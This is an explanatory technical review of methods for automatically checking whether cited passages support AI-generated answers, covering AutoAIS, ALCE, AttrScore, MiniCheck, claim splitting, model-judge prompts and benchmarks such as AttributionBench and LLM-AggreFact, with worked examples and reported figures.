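A checker can reach a correlation of 0.96 and still give many wrong verdicts. Suppose a checker passes 80% of supported answers and 20% of unsupported ones, so that one verdict in five is wrong, and that three systems support 30%, 50% and 70% of their answers. The checker passes 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38% of the first system's answers, and 50% and 62% of the others'. These pass rates rise in a straight line with the true rates, so the correlation across systems is 1. For individual answers from the middle system, the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the truth is only 0.6.

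Random mistakes mostly cancel in a total. With 1,000 questions per system, chance moves each percentage by only about 1.5 points, which is small next to differences of 12 points. The correlation also doesn't depend on the line's slope, so it stays at 1 even though the checker shrinks gaps of 20 points to 12.

A high correlation across systems therefore requires that the systems differ widely and that the checker make similar kinds of errors on all of them. The systems that Bohnet and colleagues tested did differ widely, with human ratings from 26.0% to 65.5%. Human raters scored two of the systems at 48.6% and 47.4%, but AutoAIS reversed their order, scoring them at 41.9% and 44.2%. The difference in human ratings is small enough to be chance, but AutoAIS could hardly settle which of the two was better.

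The second requirement fails if a system uses the checker to choose its output. Bohnet and colleagues tried this by retrieving 50 passages per question and citing the one with the highest AutoAIS score. Human ratings of their best system rose from 65.5% to 71.4%, but systems that chose passages this way were rated lower by humans than their AutoAIS scores would predict. Choosing the highest score selects passages that the model overrates as well as well-supported answers. Bohnet and colleagues therefore did not report AutoAIS as a result for systems that used it as a component.

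### ALCE's citation recall and precision

Bohnet and colleagues used AutoAIS to check one passage per answer, but a sentence in a longer answer may have several citations. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), which adapts citation recall and precision for an entailment model. Systems must answer 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, citing 100-word passages.

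Let s be a sentence and C the set of passages it cites. The T5 model's output φ(P, s) is 1 if the model classifies the passages P as entailing s, and 0 otherwise. When P contains several passages, the model takes them as input in one concatenated text.

- **Citation recall** of s is 1 if C contains at least one passage and φ(C, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Citation precision** of a passage c in C is 1 if s has a recall of 1 and c is not "irrelevant". Otherwise it is 0.
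- A passage c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In other words, it does not support the sentence alone, and the other passages still support the sentence after its removal.

ALCE averages recall over the sentences of an answer and precision over its citations.

Suppose an AI system writes, "The drug lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg in a 12-week trial and costs £9 a month." It cites a report of the trial (A), a price list (B) and an article about how the manufacturer makes the pills (C). A perfect entailment model would return these verdicts:

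| Passage tested | Supports the sentence alone? | Do the other two support it? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trial report | No | No | 1 |
| B, price list | No | No | 1 |
| C, manufacturing article | No | Yes | 0 |

All three passages together support the sentence, so recall is 1. Precision is 2/3, because only the manufacturing article can go without loss.

If C is replaced with a second report of the same trial, the formula treats A as irrelevant, because B and C support the sentence without it, and C as irrelevant, because A and B are enough. Precision falls to 1/3, although every citation now backs part of the sentence. Liu, Zhang and Liang's definition for human raters would count all three as precise, since each gives partial support and none is sufficient alone. Gao, Yen and colleagues acknowledge that their formula wrongly penalises partial support, but no existing model could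 detect it reliably. They tried asking ChatGPT in 2023, with poor results.

The formula also penalizes every citation in a sentence for a single unsupported detail. If the sentence included the claim that the drug prevents strokes, and no cited passage mentioned strokes, recall would be 0 and all three citations would score 0 for precision, even if they supported the rest of the sentence.

A poor answer can still score high on citation recall and precision. When Gao, Yen and colleagues submitted the top search result as the answer and cited it as its own source, both scores were 99.4%. Using only the result's first two sentences gave 98.7%, but those sentences contained less than half as many of the expected answers as ChatGPT's responses did. ALCE therefore scores fluency and correctness separately.

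### ALCE beside human ratings

Gao, Yen and colleagues paid workers to judge a random sample of answers from two of the datasets. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5 contains Reddit posts asking for simple explanations. In the rows marked "best of four", ChatGPT wrote four answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest automatic recall.

| Dataset and system | Recall, people | Recall, ALCE | Precision, people | Precision, ALCE |
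|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, ChatGPT | 74.7 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 74.4 |
| ASQA, ChatGPT, best of four | 79.3 | 83.9 | 81.9 | 80.8 |
| ASQA, Vicuna-13B | 51.6 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| ELI5, ChatGPT | 50.8 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 50.4 |
| ELI5, ChatGPT, best of four | 59.7 | 63.0 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| ELI5, Vicuna-13B | 13.4 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 18.1 |

Automatic recall is within about two points of the human figure except in the "best of four" rows. On ASQA, selecting the best answer raised automatic recall by 8.6 points but human recall by only 4.6. As with the passages AutoAIS chose, part of the apparent gain came from answers the model scored too highly.

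Agreement on individual sentences and citations was weaker. ALCE matched the human verdict on recall for 85.1% of sentences (kappa 0.70) and on precision for 77.6% of citations (kappa 0.53). It caught 82.3% of the sentences that people considered insufficiently supported, and 84.2% of its flags were right. These figures imply that about 45% of the sentences lacked full support and that ALCE wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest. As a share of all sentences, its misses came to about 8% and its false alarms to about 7%. These errors nearly cancelled, which is why the totals in the table look so accurate.

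They would not cancel out in a system with better citations. If only 5% of sentences lacked support and the two rates stayed the same, ALCE would report about 16%, more than three times the true share.

Irrelevant citations were harder to detect. ALCE caught 75.6% of them, but about a third of its flags were wrong. Gao, Yen and colleagues attribute these errors to the model's inability to recognise partial support.

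### The formulas with newer checkers

ALCE became a common standard. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found 12 studies that used all of ALCE's measures and several more that used only its citation recall or precision. Some researchers combine recall and precision into one number. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), for example, reports their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and uses the same T5 model to check citations.

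More recent work keeps the formulas but changes what goes into them. *Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web and writes illustrated technical reports. Its evaluation calculates recall and precision for small individual claims instead of whole sentences, to avoid cases of partial support. Two general language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, replace the T5 model as evaluators. The test that removes one citation at a time is unchanged.

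Wyvern's reports had a citation recall of 73.8%, compared with 52.3% for STORM and 31.5% for WikiAutoGen, two earlier report-writing systems. Much of Wyvern's shortfall came from claims without a citation, which automatically count as failures. Recall was 94.6% for claims with a citation.

A final revision stage raised Wyvern's overall recall from 60.9% to 73.8%. In this stage, one language model looks for unsupported claims and another rewrites or deletes them. The result may be inflated in the same way as ALCE's "best of four" scores, because the models that calculate recall are similar to the one that looks for unsupported claims and may miss the same ones. The volunteers who evaluated Wyvern rated whole reports, not individual citations, so their ratings cannot show how much of the gain is real.

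## How language models are prompted or trained to check citations

A general language model follows instructions, so a developer can describe in plain words what counts as support and ask for a verdict. Researchers call a language model used this way a model judge. An entailment model, by contrast, returns only the labels it learned in training. Alternatively, a developer can train a smaller language model only to check citations.

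### Prompting and fine-tuning in AttrScore

Yue and colleagues compared prompting and training in 2023 under the name AttrScore. To prompt a model, they supplied the question, the answer and the cited passage, along with definitions of their two error labels, "extrapolatory" and "contradictory". ChatGPT's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It labelled 45.1% of real search-engine answers correctly with a prompt written for citations, and 61.7% with one that presented the task as natural language inference.

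Labelled citations for fine-tuning a model (training an existing one further) were too expensive to collect, so the training data came from other tasks. It contained about 64,000 examples: 20,000 each from question answering, fact-checking and natural language inference, and 3,800 from summarisation. The errors in the question-answering examples had to be created. For example, one question asks which apostle had a thorn in his side, and the passage names Paul. Changing the answer to "Phillip", or changing "Paul" to "John" in the passage, makes the answer and passage contradict each other. Replacing the passage with an article about thorn, a letter of the Old English alphabet, produces an extrapolatory example, in which the passage neither supports nor contradicts the answer.

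For a realistic test, Yue and colleagues wrote new questions in 12 domains, put them to Microsoft's New Bing search engine and labelled 242 answers by hand. GPT-4 matched 85.1% of their labels with no examples in the prompt. The best fine-tuned model, a Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters, matched 75.2%, and ChatGPT matched 55.0%. On artificial errors, however, a fine-tuned Vicuna model scored 66.0% and GPT-4 scored 55.6%. The fine-tuned models had trained on errors generated the same way, which probably helped them on this test but not on real answers. All these models are now old, and GPT-4 powered New Bing, so it was judging its own output.

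GPT-4 did much worse on contradictions (F1 of 0.45) than on the other two labels (almost 0.9). About 31% of its errors came from overlooking fine details and 22% from misunderstanding the labels. Another 14% involved operations such as comparing numbers. In one case, an answer gave an average salary of $131,930 and the cited page gave $132,147. Yue and colleagues labelled this a contradiction, while GPT-4 accepted the figures as close enough. If a prompt doesn't specify how much rounding to allow, the model has to decide.

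### How MiniCheck's training pairs work

Swapping one name for another creates errors that are often easy to spot. Real claims tend to combine several facts, and the evidence for each may be spread over several sentences. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, designed training data with these features. Their main recipe has five steps, illustrated here with the blood-pressure trial:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into single facts. One of them might be that the trial lasted 12 weeks.
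2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination, such as "The trial began on 3 March" and "The trial ended on 26 May".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences but doesn't draw the conclusions. The document and the claim form a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences, such as the end date. If a further check finds that the remaining information doesn't establish the fact, this document and the claim form an unsupported example.
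5. The researchers pair both documents with shorter claims built from some of the facts. The document without the end date still supports a claim about blood pressure alone.

The same claim therefore appears with two documents that share a topic and most of their content, but only one supports it, so a model can't tell them apart by matching words. A second method starts from real documents, has GPT-4 summarise parts of them, and then removes one sentence at a time from the documents to see which facts in the summary lose their support.

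The two recipes produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing inference dataset and trained a Flan-T5 model with 770 million parameters. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on their collection of ten human-labelled datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. The same base model trained only on the inference dataset reached 61.4%, so most of the improvement came from the data.

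A small model could match a much larger one partly because checking a passage requires careful reading but little world knowledge. The recipe also gave GPT-4 easier questions than MiniCheck learned to answer. GPT-4 only decided whether a single fact followed from a few sentences, and the researchers combined these decisions into labels for whole claims and documents.

At 2024 prices, checking all 13,000 or so test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4, or about 0.002 cents and 0.8 cents per check. For an answer with 30 citations, that comes to a small fraction of a cent with MiniCheck and about 25 cents with GPT-4. However, MiniCheck returns only a score, with no explanation.

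Later versions address some of its limits. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* is a larger model with 7 billion parameters. It takes a document and a claim and answers yes or no, according to its listing on Ollama, a service for running open models. *FactCG* (2025) adds training examples that require several connected steps of reasoning. *InFi-Check* (2026) links each training claim to the sentences that are evidence for it. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a model with 1 billion parameters to write out its reasoning as well as a verdict. It keeps only the training examples on which GPT-4o-mini's answer matched the human label. The two differed on about 21% of examples, so this filter removes labelling mistakes but probably also many of the hardest cases.

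Retraining for a specialist field may help less than tests on familiar kinds of data suggest. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on artificial financial claims. This raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 86.7% on other claims of the same kind, but only from 58.6% to 62.6% on Fin-Fact, a separate financial dataset.

### Splitting a sentence into single facts

MiniCheck judges a whole claim at once, but many other checkers first split it into single facts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied this method to biographies written by AI systems. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Min and colleagues did not want a "partial support" label, which they considered subjective and likely to cause disagreement. They instead divided each text into "atomic facts", short statements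 with one piece of information each, and labelled every fact as supported or not. The score of a text y is:

FActScore(y) = number of supported facts in y / number of facts in y

Take the claim "In a 12-week trial, the drug lowered blood pressure and prevented strokes". A checker might split it as follows:

| Single fact | Does the passage support it? |
|---|---|
| The trial of the drug lasted 12 weeks. | Yes |
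| The drug lowered blood pressure in the trial. | Yes |
| The drug prevented strokes in the trial. | No |

The score is 2/3, but it would rise to 3/4 if the splitter also listed "There was a trial of the drug", though the claim would be the same. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their formula gives every fact equal weight. They also assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies, checked against Wikipedia, because these roughly meet the assumptions.

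A citation checker can avoid the counting problem by rejecting a sentence if it finds any of the facts unsupported, but each additional fact is then another chance to reject the sentence wrongly. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported facts, and its errors are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of sentences with four supported facts.

Tang and colleagues tested this rule and concluded that splitting was not worth the expense for accuracy alone, though it can help locate an error. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points but doubled its cost, and it lowered MiniCheck's accuracy by 1.4 points. Other checkers changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points.

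Hu, Long and Wang (2025) note in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that other researchers have also reported conflicting results. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In its experiments, splitting a claim helped only when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence. Splitting did not help, and could do harm, when every part came with the same evidence, which is usually the case when checking a claim against one cited passage. Leaving claims whole also has risks. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring failure in which the splitter left a complex claim whole and the checker accepted it on partial evidence.

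Newer models seem to gain a little from splitting answers into claims when they look for contradictions. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had four models compare answers with a reference text, either claim by claim or as a whole. When the wrong answers were common misconceptions, splitting improved accuracy by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the models. When the label depended on whether an answer was complete, splitting reduced accuracy by up to 15.5 points, because a list of an answer's claims doesn't show what the answer leaves out. The first result is more relevant to citations, since a cited sentence doesn't have to report everything in its source. However, that test was easy because the correct answers were exact copies of the reference, and every model scored at least 93% without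 splitting.

### What splitting can lose or distort

Suppose an AI system writes that a drug "prevented strokes by lowering blood pressure". A program that splits claims into separate facts might produce "The drug prevented strokes" and "The drug lowered blood pressure". The cited passage could support both facts but attribute the reduction in strokes to something else, and a checker given only the two facts would accept the claim. Splitting can also remove qualifications. If the original claim says that the drug lowered blood pressure in a 12-week trial, "The drug lowered blood pressure" is a broader claim.

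*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) lists four properties that a single-fact claim should have: it can't be split further, it keeps the original meaning, it can be verified, and it makes sense on its own. The first and last are hard to combine because a fact often needs some repeated context to make sense, and that context must also be checked. If a splitter writes "The 12-week trial tested the drug" and "The 12-week trial enrolled 412 adults", both claims will fail if the trial lasted ten weeks. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) describes this problem in splits of two sentences about Alfred Hitchcock and John Nash. The worked examples in a splitter's prompt also seemed to affect the result more than the instructions did.

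People and models often split the same sentence into claims differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 of those. Such differences are not necessarily errors, but leaving out part of a sentence is, because a checker cannot test the missing part. For example, one split examined in *WiCE* (2023) left out a phrase about a player's standing in women's tennis.

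*VetScore* (2026), a study of veterinary answers, found problems in 11 of 120 splits. Five slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete, two left a pronoun unresolved, and one contained an uninformative claim. Correcting the splits had little effect on the overall scores, but when a split changes a claim's meaning, the checker may correctly verify something the AI system never wrote.

Researchers have tried several fixes. *TriQua* (2026) keeps qualifiers such as dates and conditions attached to the fact they modify. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) splits a claim to find evidence, then rescores the evidence against the full claim. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) uses the checker's confidence to adjust the size of the pieces to suit that checker.

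Tang and colleagues also tried rewriting whole sentences so that they made sense on their own, as the AIS standard requires. GPT-4 changed 11% to 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. The checkers could apparently resolve most pronouns when given the right document.

### How strict the instructions should be

The wording of a prompt affects how many unsupported claims a model judge catches and how many supported ones it rejects. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, for a Google benchmark in which models answer requests using a document of up to 32,000 tokens. A response fails if any claim lacks support, so the task is harder than checking a single citation. They compared seven prompt templates on about 400 human-labeled responses. The table gives the catch rate followed by the false alarm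 rate for four of them.

| Template | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 27%, 7% | 5%, 4% | 6%, 1% |
| A label for each sentence | 53%, 31% | 31%, 4% | 47%, 12% |
| A label for each sentence, with strict rules | 66%, 35% | 44%, 5% | 68%, 17% |
| Strict rules and a second check | 74%, 49% | 63%, 21% | 82%, 39% |

Only about 60 of the responses were bad, so small differences in catch rate mean little, but many of the differences are large. With the first template, Gemini 1.5 Pro could barely distinguish good responses from bad ones, even though the prompt asked it to think step by step. The sentence-by-sentence templates worked much better, although they asked for each label before its explanation. Language models write in order, so an explanation that follows a label can't change it. Having to consider every sentence probably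 helped more than a general request to reason.

Under the strict rules, the judge may label a sentence "supported" only if it can quote text that fully entails the sentence, and may not use outside knowledge unless that knowledge is "truly trivial". These rules raised catch rates by 13 to 21 points and false alarm rates by only 1 to 6 points. In the second check, GPT-4o caught another 15% of the bad responses but wrongly rejected another 22% of the good ones.

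Stronger models are also sensitive to prompt wording. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) compares the original prompt with a slightly modified one on 320 labelled responses. Its figures imply that the change raised the share of bad responses GPT-5 caught from 28% to 68%, and the share of good responses it wrongly flagged from 7% to 27%. Accuracy fell from 79% to 72%, because most responses were good, but balanced accuracy rose from 60% to 70%. Differences between two judges that use different prompts may therefore be due more to the prompts than to the models.

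Strict instructions do not guarantee that a judge relies on the passage. In a small check with 40 answers, Zhang replaced each reference with one from another example. About half of the answers were copies of their original reference, so a judge relying on the new text should have changed its verdict on most of those. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 changed at most 5% of all verdicts. They may have recognised true answers from their own knowledge, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they did much worse with no reference.

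### Grades, reasoning and context

Developers also have to choose how many grades a judge can give. The FACTS prompts ultimately reduce a response to pass or fail, and Yue and colleagues use three labels. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, use a scale from 1 to 5. Their judge sees the question, the full answer and every retrieved passage, including those the answer doesn't cite. It works in three stages:

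1. It decides whether each statement needs a citation. A sentence that merely repeats the user's question does not.
2. It lists edits that would improve the citations, such as deleting a misleading source or adding a missing one.
3. It rates the citations in the light of those edits.

If an answer cited a price list as its source for the fall in blood pressure, the judge could propose deleting the price list and adding the trial report. If the answer cited a newspaper story that accurately described the trial, an ordinary support check would accept the citation, but this judge could still choose the report as a more credible source.

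Xu and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of 1,000 answers. For individual statements, their best method had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier method using GPT-4o and 0.41 for AutoAIS recall. But the human raters followed CiteEval's guidelines, which cover redundancy and credibility as well as support. The comparison therefore penalises the older methods for not measuring qualities they weren't designed to measure, and is weaker evidence of which method is best at judging support.

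In their experiments with the prompt, GPT-4o's ratings matched the human ones much better when it listed edits first than when it rated citations directly or after ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning seems to help most when it follows the criteria for the verdict. An extra grade did not always help. When Xu and colleagues gave half credit for Yue and colleagues' "extrapolatory" label, GPT-4o's correlation rose only from 0.449 to 0.450. That label covers both partly supported claims, for which half credit is roughly right, and irrelevant sources, for which it is too high.

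A judge model that sees every retrieved passage assesses whether the cited source was the best one available rather than whether it supports the claim. That assessment is useful to a developer who wants to improve citations. A reader who can open only the cited page needs to know whether that page supports the claim, so the prompt has to prevent the judge from counting support it found in other passages.

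Separate questions also need clear definitions. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) had six judges assess relevance and factual support separately. Of their 378 split decisions, 263 were about relevance, most often because a source was on the right topic but did not support the facts. The definition of relevance didn't make clear whether such a source should pass. *FACTUM* (2026) limits its judge to narrow questions about support, and the labels varied by less than 1.5% when the researchers changed the model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness. This stability is useful, but stable labels can still be wrong if the judge repeats the same mistake.

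### Panels of judges

Jacovi and colleagues used three judges from different companies because models tend to rate their own responses higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average in their tests. Differences in strictness between judges could be larger. On the public half of the benchmark, the Gemini judge accepted 91.4% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's responses, while the GPT-4o judge accepted 82.0% of the same responses. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces the influence of any one of them. The 2025 version of the benchmark uses two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

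An average is enough to rank models, but a citation checker also needs a rule for deciding about each citation. Suppose three judges each catch 60% of bad citations, wrongly flag 10% of good ones and make independent errors. Their combined performance depends on how many votes it takes to flag a citation:

| Votes needed | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 94% | 27% |
| Two | 65% | 3% |
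| Three | 22% | 0.1% |

Requiring two votes improves both rates here, but real judges often make mistakes on the same cases. If all three made the same mistakes, the panel would perform the same as one judge and cost three times as much to run.

Shared mistakes are a bigger problem when a panel also supplies the reference labels. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* treated the six judges' decisions as the right answers when comparing eight judges, whose scores on factual support were statistically indistinguishable. This suggests that a cheap judge can reproduce the panel's verdicts about as well as an expensive one, but the comparison doesn't measure how often the panel was wrong.

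## Benchmark tests against human labels

Developers can't tell whose checker is better if each tests on different data. A benchmark lets them test every checker on the same claims and passages and score it against the same human labels. AttributionBench and LLM-AggreFact are two large benchmarks for checking whether a source supports a claim, and both reuse labels from earlier annotation studies.

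### AttributionBench

Li, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionBench*, combined seven human-labelled datasets. Four of them supply both training and test examples:

- ExpertQA, in which specialists judged answers to their own questions
- Stanford-GenSearch, from the 2023 audit of search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang
- AttributedQA, the short answers with one Wikipedia paragraph each from Bohnet and colleagues
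- LFQA, which contains long answers to questions from Reddit

Three more datasets are used only for testing, to measure how well a trained checker handles unfamiliar data: BEGIN (replies in conversations), HAGRID (answers that cite short quotations) and the New Bing answers labelled by Yue and colleagues. The training set has 13,322 examples. The test set has 1,610 examples from the four sources also used in training and 1,686 from the three unfamiliar ones.

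The original datasets use different label schemes. Li and colleagues reduced them all to "attributable", which requires full support, and "not attributable". They chose equal numbers of each, so a checker that guesses is right about half the time. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, which is usually close to accuracy on balanced data. The table gives some of their scores before and after fine-tuning on the training examples.

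| Model | Familiar data, before | Familiar data, after | Unfamiliar data, before | Unfamiliar data, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.2 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4, reasoning before its verdict | 73.3 | not tested | 78.9 | not tested |
| T5 entailment model used for AutoAIS | 72.2 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| AttrScore's Flan-T5 (3 billion parameters) | 68.1 | 77.7 | 74.6 | 84.2 |

Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached about 80%, roughly the same as much smaller models, and Li and colleagues considered this far from good enough for practical use. Every model in the table did better on the unfamiliar data than on the familiar data, because ExpertQA lowered the familiar average. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 61.1% on ExpertQA, compared with 82% to 84% on the other three familiar datasets. Before fine-tuning, models also tended to accept too many claims as supported. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 accepted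 about two thirds of the unsupported claims in ExpertQA.

### LLM-AggreFact and its standings

The MiniCheck team maintains LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes its 11 datasets, in which each example has a document or set of documents, a claim, and a yes-or-no label for whether the documents support the claim. The datasets include ExpertQA, LFQA, several sets of summaries, and RAGTruth, a large set of answers that models wrote from supplied documents.

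The score is the average of the balanced accuracies on the 11 datasets. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 29,320 test claims in total, with 16,371 in RAGTruth and only 358 in WiCE. A claim in WiCE therefore affects the average about 46 times as much as one in RAGTruth.

Hobbs and Hinson also recorded the standings in mid-November 2026. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) gives the standings from a year earlier. The table compares the leaders' overall averages and their scores on four of the datasets.

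| System | Average | ExpertQA | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | | | | | |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 | 59.2 | 65.5 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2 | 60.9 | 67.6 | 77.7 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o | 75.9 | 59.6 | 68.1 | 78.5 | 84.3 |
| **November 2026** | | | | | |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 60.6 | 65.5 | 87.1 | 89.0 |

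Two similar systems, Jev and d1-ultra, follow with 78.7 and 78.5. All five are "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson built and ran on the same test, combines the answers of three models. It scored 79.51, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.47 to 80.53, so it is level with the leaders.

The best published average rose by only about two points, the width of that interval, in a year when language models improved greatly at most other tasks. Systems made real progress on WiCE and RAGTruth but none on ExpertQA, where every leading system is still only about ten points above guessing. Either ExpertQA's claims are exceptionally hard to judge or something is wrong with its labels.

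### Eight scorers on the same data

A leaderboard average can also hide a checker's failure on one dataset if it does well on most others. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) looked for such failures in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* by running eight automatic scorers on the four familiar test sets of AttributionBench and, as an extra check, on 2,150 examples from HAGRID.

Five of the scorers measure only similarity. One counts shared words. Two others, MiniLM and MPNet, turn each text into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and compare the vectors. Another combines word overlap with MiniLM's score. BERTScore gives each word its own vector, which depends on the surrounding words, and matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other. The other three scorers, MiniCheck and two entailment models, were trained to judge support. One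 entailment model was trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, and the other on both MNLI and FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia.

The table shows the AUROC of each scorer, with the best result for each dataset in bold.

| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.752 |
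| MiniLM | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.608 | 0.719 |
| MPNet | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | **0.618** | 0.750 |
| Blend | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.603 | 0.722 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | **0.909** | **0.838** | 0.569 | 0.793 |
| MNLI entailment model | **0.904** | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 | **0.800** |
| FEVER entailment model | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 | 0.787 |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 | 0.791 |

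The MNLI model is the best scorer on AttributedQA but barely better than guessing on LFQA. A different cut-off would not fix this, since AUROC covers all cut-offs. BERTScore does much better on LFQA (0.909) than on AttributedQA (0.692). Across all eight scorers, the rankings on the two datasets tend to be reversed (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, is −0.64).

Ding and colleagues tested whether people could use any of eight scorers anywhere. To pass, a scorer had to come within the 95% confidence interval of the best scorer on each of the four AttributionBench datasets, and none did. When they instead allowed a fixed shortfall, none passed at 0.05 and only MiniCheck passed at 0.10.

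BERTScore's strong result on LFQA is surprising, because a wrong date or a missing "not" should barely change a similarity score. Ding and colleagues also tested the scorers on VitaminC, in which small edits decide whether a short claim is supported. BERTScore got 0.596 there and the FEVER model got 0.894. The unsupported sentences in LFQA probably differ from their passages in topic or vocabulary, so a crude comparison can find them. BERTScore's lead over MiniCheck on LFQA was also too small to rule out chance, with only 168 test examples.

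### Why the MNLI model failed on LFQA

Not all entailment models failed on these LFQA examples. The FEVER model scored 0.720, and MiniCheck, which was trained partly on entailment data, scored 0.852.

Length is the obvious suspect. LFQA's passages average 321 words, against 103 in AttributedQA, and entailment models learn mostly from short premises. Ding and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

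- They doubled the amount of text the model could read, from 256 to 512 tokens. Its AUROC on LFQA stayed the same (0.531 and 0.527).
- They compared passages of similar length, 89 to 180 words, from different datasets. The model still scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA.
- They compared short and long passages within one dataset. The model did worse on the long ones by 0.06 on LFQA and 0.09 on ExpertQA, far less than the gap of 0.38 between the MNLI model and BERTScore on LFQA.
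- They tried HAGRID, whose claims are about as long as LFQA's. The MNLI model was the best scorer there.

HAGRID shows that long answers alone do not cause the failure, but its evidence consists of short quotations, so it provides little information about the effect of long evidence. Length seems to explain a small part of the failure, and Ding and colleagues do not explain the rest.

### Choosing a checker in advance

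Someone who needs one checker for new data might pick the one with the best average on existing benchmarks. Ding and colleagues simulated this by hiding one dataset, picking the scorer with the best average on the other three, and measuring the loss, meaning how far it fell short of the best scorer on the hidden dataset. Their AUROC figures give these choices:

| Hidden dataset | Scorer chosen | Its AUROC | Best AUROC | Loss |
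|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | MNLI model | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |

The average loss is 0.172. Using MiniCheck for everything would have given an average loss of 0.044, the lowest of the eight. However, nobody could have known this without seeing all four datasets, so the comparison is biased in MiniCheck's favor.

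The rule may also have failed largely because it was based on only three datasets. Ding and colleagues repeated the audit on eight datasets from LLM-AggreFact, with 7,336 examples. Again, no scorer was best on every dataset, and the MNLI model's scores ranged from 0.494 to 0.946. But MiniCheck has the highest average in the published results whichever dataset is left out, so the same rule would have chosen it every time, with an average loss of 0.015. However, MiniCheck's developers also assembled this benchmark and may have designed the model with its kinds of data in mind.

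ClaimVerify, one of these eight datasets, comes from the same search-engine audit as Stanford-GenSearch, although Ding and colleagues describe the eight as separate from the first four. BERTScore scored higher than MiniCheck on Stanford-GenSearch (0.838 to 0.783) but lower on ClaimVerify (0.693 to 0.764). Apparently, the way researchers select and prepare examples can change which checker scores higher, even when the examples come from the same study.

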